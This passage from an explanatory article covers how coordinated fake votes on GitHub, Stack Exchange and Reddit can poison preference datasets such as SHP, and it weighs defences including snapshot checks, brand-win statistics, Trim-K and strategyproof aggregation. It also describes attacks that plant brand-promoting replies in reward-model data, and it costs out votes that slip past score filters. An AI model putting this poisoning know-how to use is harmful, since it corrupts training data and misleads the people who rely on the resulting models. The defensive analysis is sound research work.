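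Researchers estimated how many fakes StarScout missed by testing it on a malware campaign that others had already exposed. StarScout found 688 of the campaign's 847 projects (81%) and 76% of its 15,672 accounts. All of those projects had more than 50 suspicious stars, so the test doesn't show how well StarScout would find smaller campaigns.

False accusations are harder to measure, because nobody can tell from outside whether a particular star is sincere. He and colleagues checked instead how many of the flagged projects and accounts had disappeared from GitHub:

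| | Flagged as part of a campaign | Random comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Projects deleted | 90% | 5% |
| Accounts deleted | 57% | 4% |

The difference is strong evidence that StarScout mostly finds real abuse. The evidence is less clear for accounts that acted in lockstep, 49% of which had disappeared. Either StarScout makes more mistakes with these accounts or GitHub concentrates on removing malicious projects. Hao He and colleagues say that their evidence alone would not justify punishing anyone, and that GitHub would need private information such as IP addresses.

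Only 78 of the projects with campaigns appeared in the part of GitHub's trending list that the researchers could check. They take this as a sign that GitHub's ranking filters out most fake popularity. A dataset builder who copies raw star counts or vote totals doesn't benefit from such a filter.

### Serial votes on Stack Exchange

Stack Exchange runs a daily program that looks for accounts that have cast many votes on one person's posts in a short time. The program reverses those votes and the resulting changes to the recipient's reputation points. The company keeps the exact thresholds secret so that people can't stay just below them.

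This works well against a user who holds a grudge or upvotes everything a friend has written, but it does little against ten accounts that each vote once on the same answer.

In *Reputation Gaming in Stack Overflow* (2021), Mazloomzadeh, Uddin and colleagues studied 1,697 posts from the network's own discussion sites and identified four types of cheating, including vote exchanges. They wrote programs to find isolated groups of users and sudden jumps in reputation. Stack Overflow had already reduced the reputation of roughly 60–80% of the users these programs flagged. This overlap suggests the programs work, but it can't show how much cheating both the programs and Stack Overflow missed.

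### What Reddit's figures show

According to PPC Land (2026), Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, wrote in a post on 16 June 2026 that the site revokes nearly 2 million inauthentic votes a day and blocks up to 23 million views of spam. Reddit had reported in April that it removes 100,000 automated accounts a day. Social Media Today describes the revoked votes as votes on posts, so the total may not include votes on comments, which determine preference pairs.

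In July, Reddit said it looks for warning signs as soon as someone creates an account. It also uses language models to find "highly subtle, coordinated patterns of fake behavior and artificial hype", as Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* (2026) reports. If an account looks automated, its owner must prove that a person runs it.

The number of revoked votes doesn't show how many fake votes Reddit missed. The same 2 million a day could come from a very good system or a very poor one:

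| Share of fake votes caught | Fake votes revoked per day | Fake votes missed per day |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 million | 0.2 million |
| 50% | 2 million | 2 million |
| 10% | 2 million | 18 million |

Some of the revoked votes may also have been genuine. A rise in the total could result from more cheating or better detection. Social Media Today took the spam figures as a sign of more fake activity, but Reddit attributed the growth in detected spam mainly to better tools, according to The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026).

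Such totals can be misleading. When Facebook introduced SynchroTrap, its existing defences against fake page likes, Instagram follows and suspicious logins had missed about 87% of the accounts that SynchroTrap then found in these three areas.

A better test would be to buy votes for trial posts and count how many remain, as NATO's researchers did on seven other platforms. The test should also record how long each vote lasts, because a vote can influence other voters or enter a dataset before Reddit revokes it.

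The example campaign against SHP used 17,500 votes, less than 1% of the number Reddit revokes in a day. Reddit's published figures would look the same whether it caught all of those votes or none.

### Fuzzed, hidden and delayed scores

Platforms also make it harder for attackers to find out whether their votes count. Reddit has long made small random changes to the vote numbers it displays, a practice known as vote fuzzing. As a result, an attacker can't tell whether Reddit has stopped counting an account's votes by casting one vote and reloading the page, and instead has to reload many times or test several accounts together.

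Fuzzing adds errors to copied scores. Reddit does not disclose how much it changes scores, so the table shows how two comments would compare if a site added −1, 0 or +1 to each score with equal probability.

| True gap in score | Correct order | Displayed as a tie | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 22% | 11% |
| 2 | 89% | 11% | 0% |
| 3 or more | 100% | 0% | 0% |

If two comments have equal true scores, their displayed scores differ two thirds of the time, and a dataset that ignores posting times gains a meaningless pair. Under SHP's timestamp rule, a meaningless pair is added one third of the time, when the later comment has the higher displayed score. These errors are random, so they do much less harm than a campaign of the same size. They matter most in data like Stack Exchange's with tiny score gaps, if the site fuzzes its scores at all.

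Hiding a comment's score for the first few hours keeps attackers from seeing their progress directly, though they can still watch whether the comment moves up the page. Anyone who copies the thread during this time gets no usable score for the comment, but hiding it doesn't make later copies less accurate.

A site can also delay displaying votes, which slows down manipulators who are testing their accounts. A copy of a thread made while people are still voting then leaves out the newest votes. This puts later comments at a disadvantage because more of their votes are recent, so some genuine pairs fail the timestamp rule. The delay does not affect copies of old threads.

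Cancelling fake votes after a delay is riskier for datasets than rejecting them immediately, because any copy made before the cancellation includes the fake votes. However, the delay helps protect the forum. If a platform rejects a fake vote immediately, the attacker can work out what gave the account away. If it cancels the vote days later along with many others, the attacker learns much less.

### AI-run accounts and real crowds

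Some sellers of fake likes had learned to keep their accounts from acting in lockstep long before language models could write convincing posts. *Measuring, Characterizing, and Detecting Facebook Like Farms* (2017) describes sellers whose accounts liked seemingly random pages and avoided sudden bursts of likes. Detection methods based on timing and shared targets missed these accounts, but a classifier that examined their posts caught them with high accuracy.

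Language models give each account a believable history, which weakens that kind of check and defeats StarScout's search for accounts that did almost nothing except give one star. PPC Land reports that Reddit's moderators have noticed bot farms using a privacy setting to hide their accounts' past posts.

Attackers who use AI still need several accounts to vote on the same comment, and AI doesn't supply phone numbers, devices or internet addresses for those accounts. AI should therefore weaken methods that use the vote log less than methods that judge what an account writes. Checks for a human owner raise the attacker's costs, but people can pass them on a bot's behalf. Between 5% and 15% of the accounts that SynchroTrap caught were caught again, in some cases because someone had passed Facebook's puzzle or text-message check.

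A brigade of real people is harder to detect with any of these methods, and its members can prove they are human. Lockstep detection needs the same accounts to vote together on several items, but a raid may involve one thread and a different crowd each time. Votes on a single thread also don't form a dense group. SumUp would count most of the votes, because each member has real friends.

The best clue to coordinated voting is still a burst of votes from newcomers who followed the same link. A platform could leave these votes out of the score, but this would also remove votes from friendly links, which are far more common than hostile ones.

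A forum may have good reasons to welcome those visitors and count their votes. Someone building a preference dataset is more likely to want the opinions of regular readers, but can't separate their votes from the visitors' votes without the vote log. Reddit could solve this by giving researchers a second score for each comment, based only on votes from regular members of the subreddit, without having to decide whether anyone had cheated.

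## What dataset builders can check and how training can resist

A dataset builder who copies a forum gets each comment's text, posting time and total score, but not the names of the people who voted. Builders therefore can't use the methods that platforms use to find coordinated accounts, but they can still look for signs of manipulation in how scores change, where visitors come from and what the winning comments recommend. They can also choose training methods that limit the damage from the wrong labels they miss.

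### Copying a thread more than once

A single copy of a thread shows that a comment has 13 points, but not whether it gained them over a month or in ten minutes. Repeated copies can show this. In *Reputation Gaming in Stack Overflow*, Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared public copies of the site's data from September 2018, December 2018 and March 2019, looking for users whose reputation had jumped. They checked their results by looking at whether the site had taken the points back, which appears on a user's reputation page as "voting corrected".

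A builder could also use these corrections to leave out answers whose authors had votes reversed at about the same time. Some of those authors did nothing wrong, because an admirer or an enemy may have cast the votes.

For comments, the snapshots would have to be hours apart instead of months. The builder could then compare each comment with its neighbours, since a thread that suddenly becomes popular should bring votes to most of them. If comments B, C and D each gain one point in an hour and E gains ten, E deserves a closer look. This check is plausible, but the Stack Overflow test doesn't show how well it works. It could miss bought votes if the buyer asks for slow delivery, and it could flag a good new answer that rises quickly without manipulation.

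Snapshots of posts can reveal more than snapshots of comments. *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* (2015) explains that Reddit used to display separate totals for upvotes and downvotes and fuzz both by the same amount, which left the score accurate. It later replaced the totals with the score and the percentage of upvotes. If s is the score and p the share of upvotes, the number of votes is

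n = s / (2p − 1).

A post with a score of 60 and 80% upvotes has about 100 votes, 80 up and 20 down. If its score then rises to 70, the new percentage shows how many votes of each kind it gained. At 82%, it gained ten upvotes and no downvotes, while at 68% it gained about 50 upvotes and 40 downvotes. Reddit describes the new figures only as fairly accurate, so these counts have small errors. SHP records the percentage for posts but not for comments.

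A builder has to start taking snapshots of a thread while it is new, because its earlier states can't be captured later. SHP's builders began with the most popular posts of all time, many of which were presumably old by then.

Snapshots would also miss what Glenski and Weninger call vote nudging, in which someone asks a few friends to upvote a new post or comment. They consider it the most common type of manipulation. They think spam filters can catch most large brigades, but say it is hard to know how much nudging happens. One or two early votes don't look unusual, and the later votes they attract are genuine.

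### Links from other communities

A jump in score is more suspicious if someone has just posted a link to the thread elsewhere. Kumar and colleagues showed that public data can reveal visits from such links. They also built a neural network to predict which links would bring in more commenters than usual. According to *The anatomy of Reddit* (2018), a survey of research on the site, the network uses the text of the post and social features of the users and communities.

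These tests concerned comments, so using links to find manipulated votes is still an inference. A builder who finds a link followed by a jump could discard the thread or use scores copied before the link appeared. Discarding every linked thread would waste data, because not every link brings in an unusual number of commenters. Links in private chat groups don't appear in Reddit's data.

### Waiting for the platform to act

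Builders can also wait until the forum has cancelled the fake votes it recognises. Stack Overflow's automatic process runs every day, but its staff also cancel votes by hand after investigations, which presumably takes longer. The delay on Reddit is unknown. The NATO researchers' purchases on other platforms suggest that waiting has mixed results. After four weeks, some platforms had removed much of the fake engagement, but Bluesky had removed none.

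Waiting for a forum to cancel fake votes works better if the dataset builder saves a copy of the scores both before and after the wait. If a comment loses eight points overnight while neighbouring comments lose none, the forum may have cancelled votes on it. The builder can then drop the comment, which also removes the influence of any genuine votes that the fake ones attracted. The later copy alone would still include those genuine votes.

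### Brands that win too often

An attacker who wants to promote something has to make it win repeatedly. A builder can check for this by taking all pairs in which only one comment mentions a given brand and counting how often that comment wins. If the brand made no difference, that comment should win about half the time. For 60 independent pairs, the expected number of wins is 30, with a standard deviation of √(60 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 3.9, so 48 wins would be more than four standard deviations above the expected number.

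This calculation works only if the pairs come from different threads, because one popular comment can win dozens of pairs. A builder who checks thousands of brands will find some extreme results by chance, and some products win because people like them. A reviewer can therefore use the count to decide where to look, but not to prove manipulation. The check is harder to apply to claims than to brands, since people can express the same claim in many ways. The case for it rests on statistical reasoning, not on an experiment with manipulated votes.

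### Asking another reward model

Dataset builders could also train a reward model on other data and discard the pairs that it ranks differently from the votes. Results from Baumgärtner and colleagues suggest that this would work poorly on SHP. Their clean reward model ranked 27.4% of the genuine pairs differently from the votes, but only 20.1% of the pairs in which a planted reply beat an ordinary one, because it already tended to score the planted replies higher. The table applies their average rates to the poisoned training set.

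| Type of pair | Pairs | Share the clean model rejects | Pairs removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 348,718 | 27.4% | about 95,500 |
| Planted reply beats ordinary reply | 2,000 | 20.1% | about 400 |
| Planted reply beats one with the opposite attitude | 750 | 50.7% | about 380 |
| Ordinary reply beats one with the opposite attitude | 750 | 79.9% | about 600 |

The filter would discard more than a quarter of the genuine data but only 39% of the planted pairs, so the poison ratio would fall from 1% to about 0.8%. The most common type of planted pair would become a slightly larger share of the data.

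A model trained on something other than Reddit might do better. On Anthropic's data, the clean model rejected 42% of pairs in which a planted reply beat an ordinary one, compared with 28% of genuine pairs. The check should also work better on flipped labels, since a model that agrees with 72.6% of genuine labels would reject about the same share of flipped ones. But if only 1% of the labels were flipped, fewer than 3% of the rejected pairs would have flipped labels.

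### Stricter rules for scores

Builders can also change the rules that turn scores into pairs. In the earlier thread, for example, comments A to E have scores of 40, 12, 9, 15 and 3. Under the timestamp rule, D beats B and C. Ten fake upvotes on E add two false pairs, in which E also beats B and C.

Stanford's dataset card suggests keeping only pairs in which the winner has at least twice the loser's score. E would then need 24 points to double B's score of 12, which takes 21 fake upvotes. But the filter also discards both genuine pairs, because D's score is only 1.25 times B's and 1.67 times C's. The thread therefore contributes nothing if the attacker buys ten votes, but it contributes two false pairs and no genuine ones if the attacker knows the rule and buys 21.

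Downvotes weaken the filter further. An attacker could use 17 downvotes to lower B and C to the minimum score of 2, then give E one upvote. E then has 4 points, exactly double their scores. At the advertised prices of one cent per downvote and two per upvote, this costs 19 cents. Without the filter, the 17 downvotes would be enough, at 17 cents. The filter doubles the price of an attack that uses only upvotes but adds only two cents to this one, although readers might notice two decent answers falling to the bottom.

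Taking logarithms of the scores is a gentler way to ignore small differences. Anthropic's 2021 method rounded log₂(1 + upvotes) to the nearest whole number and did not pair answers with the same result. In this thread, answers A to E get 5, 4, 3, 4 and 2. D now ties with B but still beats C, so one genuine pair remains. E needs 19 fake upvotes to reach the 22 points that beat both B and C, but it then beats D as well.

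| Rule added to the timestamp rule | Genuine pairs left | Upvotes E needs to beat B and C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 10 |
| Winner has at least double the score | 0 | 21 |
| Rounded logarithms must differ | 1 | 19 |

Because of rounding, 10 upvotes give a value of 3 and 11 give 4, so one vote can still create a pair at that boundary. A builder can avoid this by leaving the logarithms unrounded and requiring a difference of at least 1, which is nearly the same as requiring double the score.

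A cap of five pairs per post stops a planted comment from winning dozens of pairs in a long thread, but it does nothing in the five-comment thread, which has only four pairs even after the attack. The cap can also raise the share of false pairs by removing genuine ones. SHP has roughly 39,000 training posts, so a cap of five leaves at most 195,000 genuine pairs. If an attacker has spread 3,500 false pairs so thinly that the cap removes none of them, their share rises from 1% to about 1.8%. Limiting how many pairs each comment can win would target planted comments more directly.

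Stanford tested the double-score filter and the cap together on the cooking forum. A reward model trained on the resulting smaller dataset was more accurate on test pairs in which the winner had less than 3.5 times the loser's score, and the builders saw no real downside. This is a good reason to use both for data quality, but the test involved no manipulation and doesn't show which one helped.

### Why planted replies are hard to find

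Baumgärtner and colleagues considered detection a weak defence against their attack. Routine testing did not reveal it, and the prompts contained no unusual trigger word that a filter could catch. The researchers compared planted replies with popular genuine ones by meaning and by shared wording. The two were so similar that the researchers expected anomaly detection and clustering to fail.

That similarity arose partly because PaLM 2 produced the planted replies by rewriting popular ones. One planted reply repeats a long comment about bed bugs almost word for word, then adds a sentence about Coca Cola. Such a reply may fit in with the whole dataset, but a search for near copies within a thread should find it. Another recommends Pfizer's vaccine to someone looking for a German bread recipe. A human reader would notice that at once, but a careful attacker would avoid both mistakes.

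As a group, the planted replies also used different words from the genuine ones. Baumgärtner and colleagues measured this with KL divergence, which is zero when two collections use words in the same proportions. On SHP, it was 0.108 between the winning and losing genuine replies and 0.319 between the winning genuine replies and the planted ones. A builder doesn't know which replies are planted, but the gap gives some support to searching for brands that win unusually often.

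One of their tests suggests a check on the finished reward model. They replaced each target in the planted replies with a similar name, such as Pepsi for Coca Cola or BP for Shell. On SHP, the poisoned models preferred the planted replies to the original winners 89.8% of the time before the swap and 75.4% after it. On Anthropic's data, the rate fell from 87.8% to 63.8%. Developers could run the same test on brands that matter to them. A large change in score when only the name changes would be suspicious, although people may have honest reasons to prefer one brand.

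Checks can help even if they miss most of the planted pairs. When Baumgärtner and colleagues added 2,000 pairs to SHP instead of 3,500, the reward models preferred planted replies to original winners 78.7% of the time. Their attacks on language models had almost always needed a rate of at least 82.8% to succeed. The rate averaged 72.6% for planted criticism but 84.9% for planted praise, so removing 1,500 of the 3,500 pairs might not stop an advertiser.

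*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a way to detect inputs that reverse a reward model's preferences, including prompts with a secret trigger. The method trains a classifier on matched normal and altered inputs to recognise unusual patterns in the features that a sparse autoencoder finds inside the model. It is more useful against backdoors than against a vote campaign that makes one brand win more often, because such a campaign leaves no altered input to recognise.

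### Separate data for separate stages

Baumgärtner and colleagues were more hopeful about separating the data that trains the reward model from the data that the language model imitates. In best-of-N training, the language model has to produce the planted opinion and the reward model has to choose it, so an attacker who can poison only one of the two datasets may fail.

The evidence is the test in which a clean reward model ranked a poisoned language model's replies and rarely chose the planted opinion at first. The test only approximates the defence, because it didn't include training a language model on the clean reward model's choices.

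Poisoning only the reward model can still work if the language model already mentions the target often enough, which in the experiments meant in more than 5.3% of replies. Well-known brands are the most likely to reach that level in conversations about their own products.

The datasets for imitation and for the reward model also need to come from different sources. If a builder splits Reddit threads randomly between them, a campaign across many threads will poison both. Using forum comments for imitation and paid annotators' judgements for the reward model would be safer. Separating the sources probably protects DPO less, because DPO trains the language model directly on preference pairs. In experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, poisoned pairs alone were enough to attack DPO but not training with a separate reward model.

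### Correcting for random mistakes

Some training methods accept that a dataset contains wrong labels and adjust the loss. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assumed that every label has the same chance ε of being reversed, independently of the others, and that ε is below one half. If L(w,l) is the ordinary DPO loss when the dataset marks reply w as better than reply l, their corrected loss is

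L̂(w,l) = [(1 − ε)·L(w,l) − ε·L(l,w)] / (1 − 2ε).

The corrected loss subtracts a little of the loss that the opposite label would have given. Let a be the loss for the true label and b the loss for the reversed one. The label is right with probability 1 − ε, in which case the numerator is (1 − ε)a − εb. It is wrong with probability ε, in which case the numerator is (1 − ε)b − εa. The b terms cancel in the average, leaving [(1 − ε)² − ε²]a, which equals (1 − 2ε)a. Dividing by 1 − 2ε gives a, the loss for clean data.

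For example, if a is 0.31, b is 1.31 and ε is 0.1, the corrected loss is about 0.19 for a right label and 1.44 for a wrong one. Weighted at 90% and 10%, these losses average 0.31, which equals a. The same correction works for a reward model's loss.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 Large, which they trained to complete film reviews in a positive tone. They reversed 40% of the labels at random and had a separate model rate the reviews. Training on clean labels gave a score of 0.99. With the noisy labels, ordinary DPO scored 0.88 after 1,000 steps, and the corrected version scored 0.99. With a reward model and reinforcement learning, the correction raised the score from 0.78 to 0.94.

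The theory by Chowdhury and colleagues implies that the number of pairs the correction requires grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the share of labels that are wrong. This factor is about 1.6 when 10% of the labels are wrong and 25 when 40% are. Developers also have to estimate ε, and Chowdhury and colleagues suggest trying several values and testing the results.

Bad luck in early votes may resemble random mistakes, but a vote campaign leaves most threads alone and changes selected pairs in the same direction. The correction can then backfire. Compared with ordinary DPO, it adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to the strength with which every pair, including a mislabeled one, changes the model. When ε is 0.3, the addition is 0.75. The effects of random wrong labels tend to cancel, but an attacker's labels all support the same goal.

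### Removing the pairs with the largest possible effect

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, by Yang, Xu and Lai, is about deliberate flips. It builds on their earlier finding that flipping a pair in a log-linear model shifts the gradient by a fixed amount. A defender can calculate the size of that shift before training, without knowing which labels are wrong. For pair i it is

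sᵢ = β‖ψ(preferred reply) − ψ(rejected reply)‖,

where ψ is the list of a reply's features. Two nearly identical replies have a small sᵢ, so reversing their label hardly matters. Reversing the label on two very different replies can matter a great deal. The value is the same whichever reply the dataset marks as better, so an attacker can't change it by flipping the label.

Trim-K removes the K pairs with the largest values and trains on the rest. It doesn't try to identify the flipped pairs. Soft-Trim-K keeps every pair but gives the top K less weight. The pair ranked r gets a weight of

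exp(−(K + 1 − r)/τ) if r is at most K, and 1 otherwise.

If K is 3 and τ is 1, the top three pairs get weights of about 0.05, 0.14 and 0.37. A larger τ brings these weights closer to 1.

Yang, Xu and Lai prove a limit on the damage from any K flips. Let N be the number of pairs, δ the largest sᵢ among the pairs that Trim-K keeps, and B the largest change that trimming makes to the average gradient on clean data. The average gradient then differs from that of the full clean dataset by at most

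B + Kδ/(N − K).

This limit doesn't prove that trimming is better than doing nothing. If S is the sum of the K largest sᵢ, K flips can change ordinary DPO's average gradient by at most S/N. The paper's general upper limit on B is (Kδ + S)/N, which is at least S/N. Trimming improves the guarantee only if B is much smaller than this upper limit.

They tested the methods on 160,000 SHP pairs, using a log-linear model with 384 features per reply. They flipped 30% of the labels, which they describe as a severe stress test rather than an estimate of real attacks. The flips were random, concentrated on pairs with the largest sᵢ, or chosen to move the model in the opposite direction from clean training. The table shows how far each model's choices among 100 replies were from those of a model trained on clean data, measured by KL divergence. Lower is better, and 0 means identical choices.

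| Training method | No flips | Random flips | Flips with the largest effects | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Noise-corrected DPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO with a penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with a penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
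| Soft-Trim-K with a penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |

The penalty discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. Noise correction worked best against random flips but made targeted flips much more harmful. Trim-K did very well when the attacker flipped exactly the pairs it removes. Under the targeted attack, the trimmed group contained only 42% of the flipped pairs, and trimming without a penalty was worse than no defence. Most of the improvement under that attack came from the penalty, and trimming added a little more. WDPO, an earlier method designed for preferences that differ between groups or change over time, did slightly better still, at 0.103.

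They also tested DR-DPO, a method that gives less weight to pairs whose labels conflict with the predictions of the model being trained. Its result under targeted flips was 1.066, nearly four times as far from clean training as ordinary DPO. Once a model has learned the attacker's labels, the genuine ones start to look like mistakes. This is a good reason to look for suspicious labels with a reward model trained on other data.

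### The cost on clean data

The zeros in the first column apply only if the defender knows there is no attack and sets K to 0. When Yang, Xu and Lai kept K at 48,000 on clean data, Trim-K ended 0.018 away from ordinary training and Soft-Trim-K 0.007 away. Discarding useful pairs therefore accounts for all of Trim-K's 0.018 against flips with the largest effects. The penalty causes a larger difference, 0.069. These figures measure differences in the models' choices, not in the quality of their answers.

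That drawback matters because real campaigns are likely to be small. In further tests on 6,000 SHP pairs, Yang, Xu and Lai varied the share of targeted flips. They measured the distance over two replies instead of 100, so the numbers aren't comparable with those above.

| Labels flipped | Ordinary DPO | Trim-K | DPO with a penalty | Trim-K with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
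| 10% | 0.035 | 0.042 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| 20% | 0.076 | 0.087 | 0.040 | 0.038 |
| 30% | 0.110 | 0.126 | 0.043 | 0.039 |

At 5%, every defence in the table did more harm than good. A forum campaign would probably change a much smaller share of a large dataset, so using these methods as routine protection would usually do harm without any benefit. They make more sense for a small dataset on a subject that people have strong reasons to manipulate.

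Choosing K is also difficult, because the guarantee holds only if K is at least the number of flips, which nobody knows. In a test with 20% of the labels flipped, the versions with a penalty beat ordinary DPO for every K tested, from 0 to 32% of the data. But the penalty alone reduced the distance on SHP from 0.074 to 0.039, and trimming 32% of the pairs reduced it only to 0.036.

The guarantee also requires fixed features. In a neural network, the effect of flipping a pair changes during training. Yang, Xu and Lai found that trimming with a penalty still helped a very small network when 30% of pairs were flipped, but they have no proof for that case or for a full language model.

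### Injected and missing pairs

The theory fits datasets such as *StackExchange Paired*, where votes can reverse labels. In SHP, votes can only add or remove pairs.

The guarantee doesn't cover injected pairs, because the clean dataset has no correct version of them. A similar limit may be possible, because an injected pair also contributes less than its own sᵢ to the total gradient. But an attacker who writes the planted reply can influence sᵢ. If the planted reply is nearly the same as the reply it beats, apart from a brand name, sᵢ will be small and Trim-K will keep the pair. The attacker would need more such pairs, since each has less effect, while Trim-K would use its K removals on genuine pairs.

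Missing pairs are a harder problem because no training method can give more weight to pairs that aren't in the dataset. If fake downvotes push a comment below SHP's minimum score, all its pairs disappear. A builder with earlier snapshots could restore them.

### Rules that reward honest feedback

Another line of research tries to remove the reason to cheat. A rule for combining preferences is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting what they want. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) explains that ordinary preference training isn't strategyproof because, when people disagree for reasons the model can't see, it combines their preferences much like a Borda count, a voting method that gives each option points for its place in every voter's ranking.

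Suppose three people rank replies A, B, C and two people rank them B, A, C. With two points for first place and one for second, A gets 8 points and B gets 7. If the two supporters of B dishonestly put A last, A falls to 6 and B wins. Forum voters can do the same by downvoting a good answer that competes with their favourite.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a single dishonest annotator can make one existing training method produce an almost arbitrarily bad model. In their example, the annotator exaggerates a preference about something that nobody, including the annotator, cares about. They also proved that with k annotators, any strategyproof method, meaning one where annotators can't gain by lying, can produce a model that gives as little as 1/k of the average satisfaction that the best model would give.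 The proof relies on a voting theorem, which states that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one fixed person or always choose between the same two options.

They avoid this result by adding assumptions about which models are possible and accepting a rule that is only approximately strategyproof. Their method estimates each annotator's preferences separately and takes the median weight for each feature. It then picks the model that does best under the least favourable estimate consistent with the data. The median limits how much one person can gain by exaggerating. If five people's weights for recommending a brand are 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 100, the average is about 20 but the median is 0.1. The remaining incentive to lie shrinks as each annotator labels more pairs.

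*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies other strategyproof rules, including random dictatorship, which picks one participant at random and follows that person's wishes. Nobody gains by lying, because a lie matters only when the liar is picked, and then it gives the liar a worse result. On a forum, though, someone with 100 accounts would have 100 chances of being picked.

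Several groups have proposed paying annotators in ways that reward honesty. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) points out that these schemes mostly deal with a single round of feedback, while people who take part repeatedly can misreport now to gain influence later. Payments are also a poor fit for forums, where people vote for free. *Users as Annotators* (2025) looks at unpaid, unvetted chatbot users. It uses differences in performance between models to judge how reliable users' comparisons are, then filters or weights the data accordingly.

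Dataset builders can't apply the median rule to forum data because it doesn't record who voted for what. A platform could apply the rule to its own vote log, but it would still have to find the fake accounts first. A median protects honest voters from one person with one account, but if ten of a comment's fifteen voters are sock puppets run by the same person, that person controls the median.
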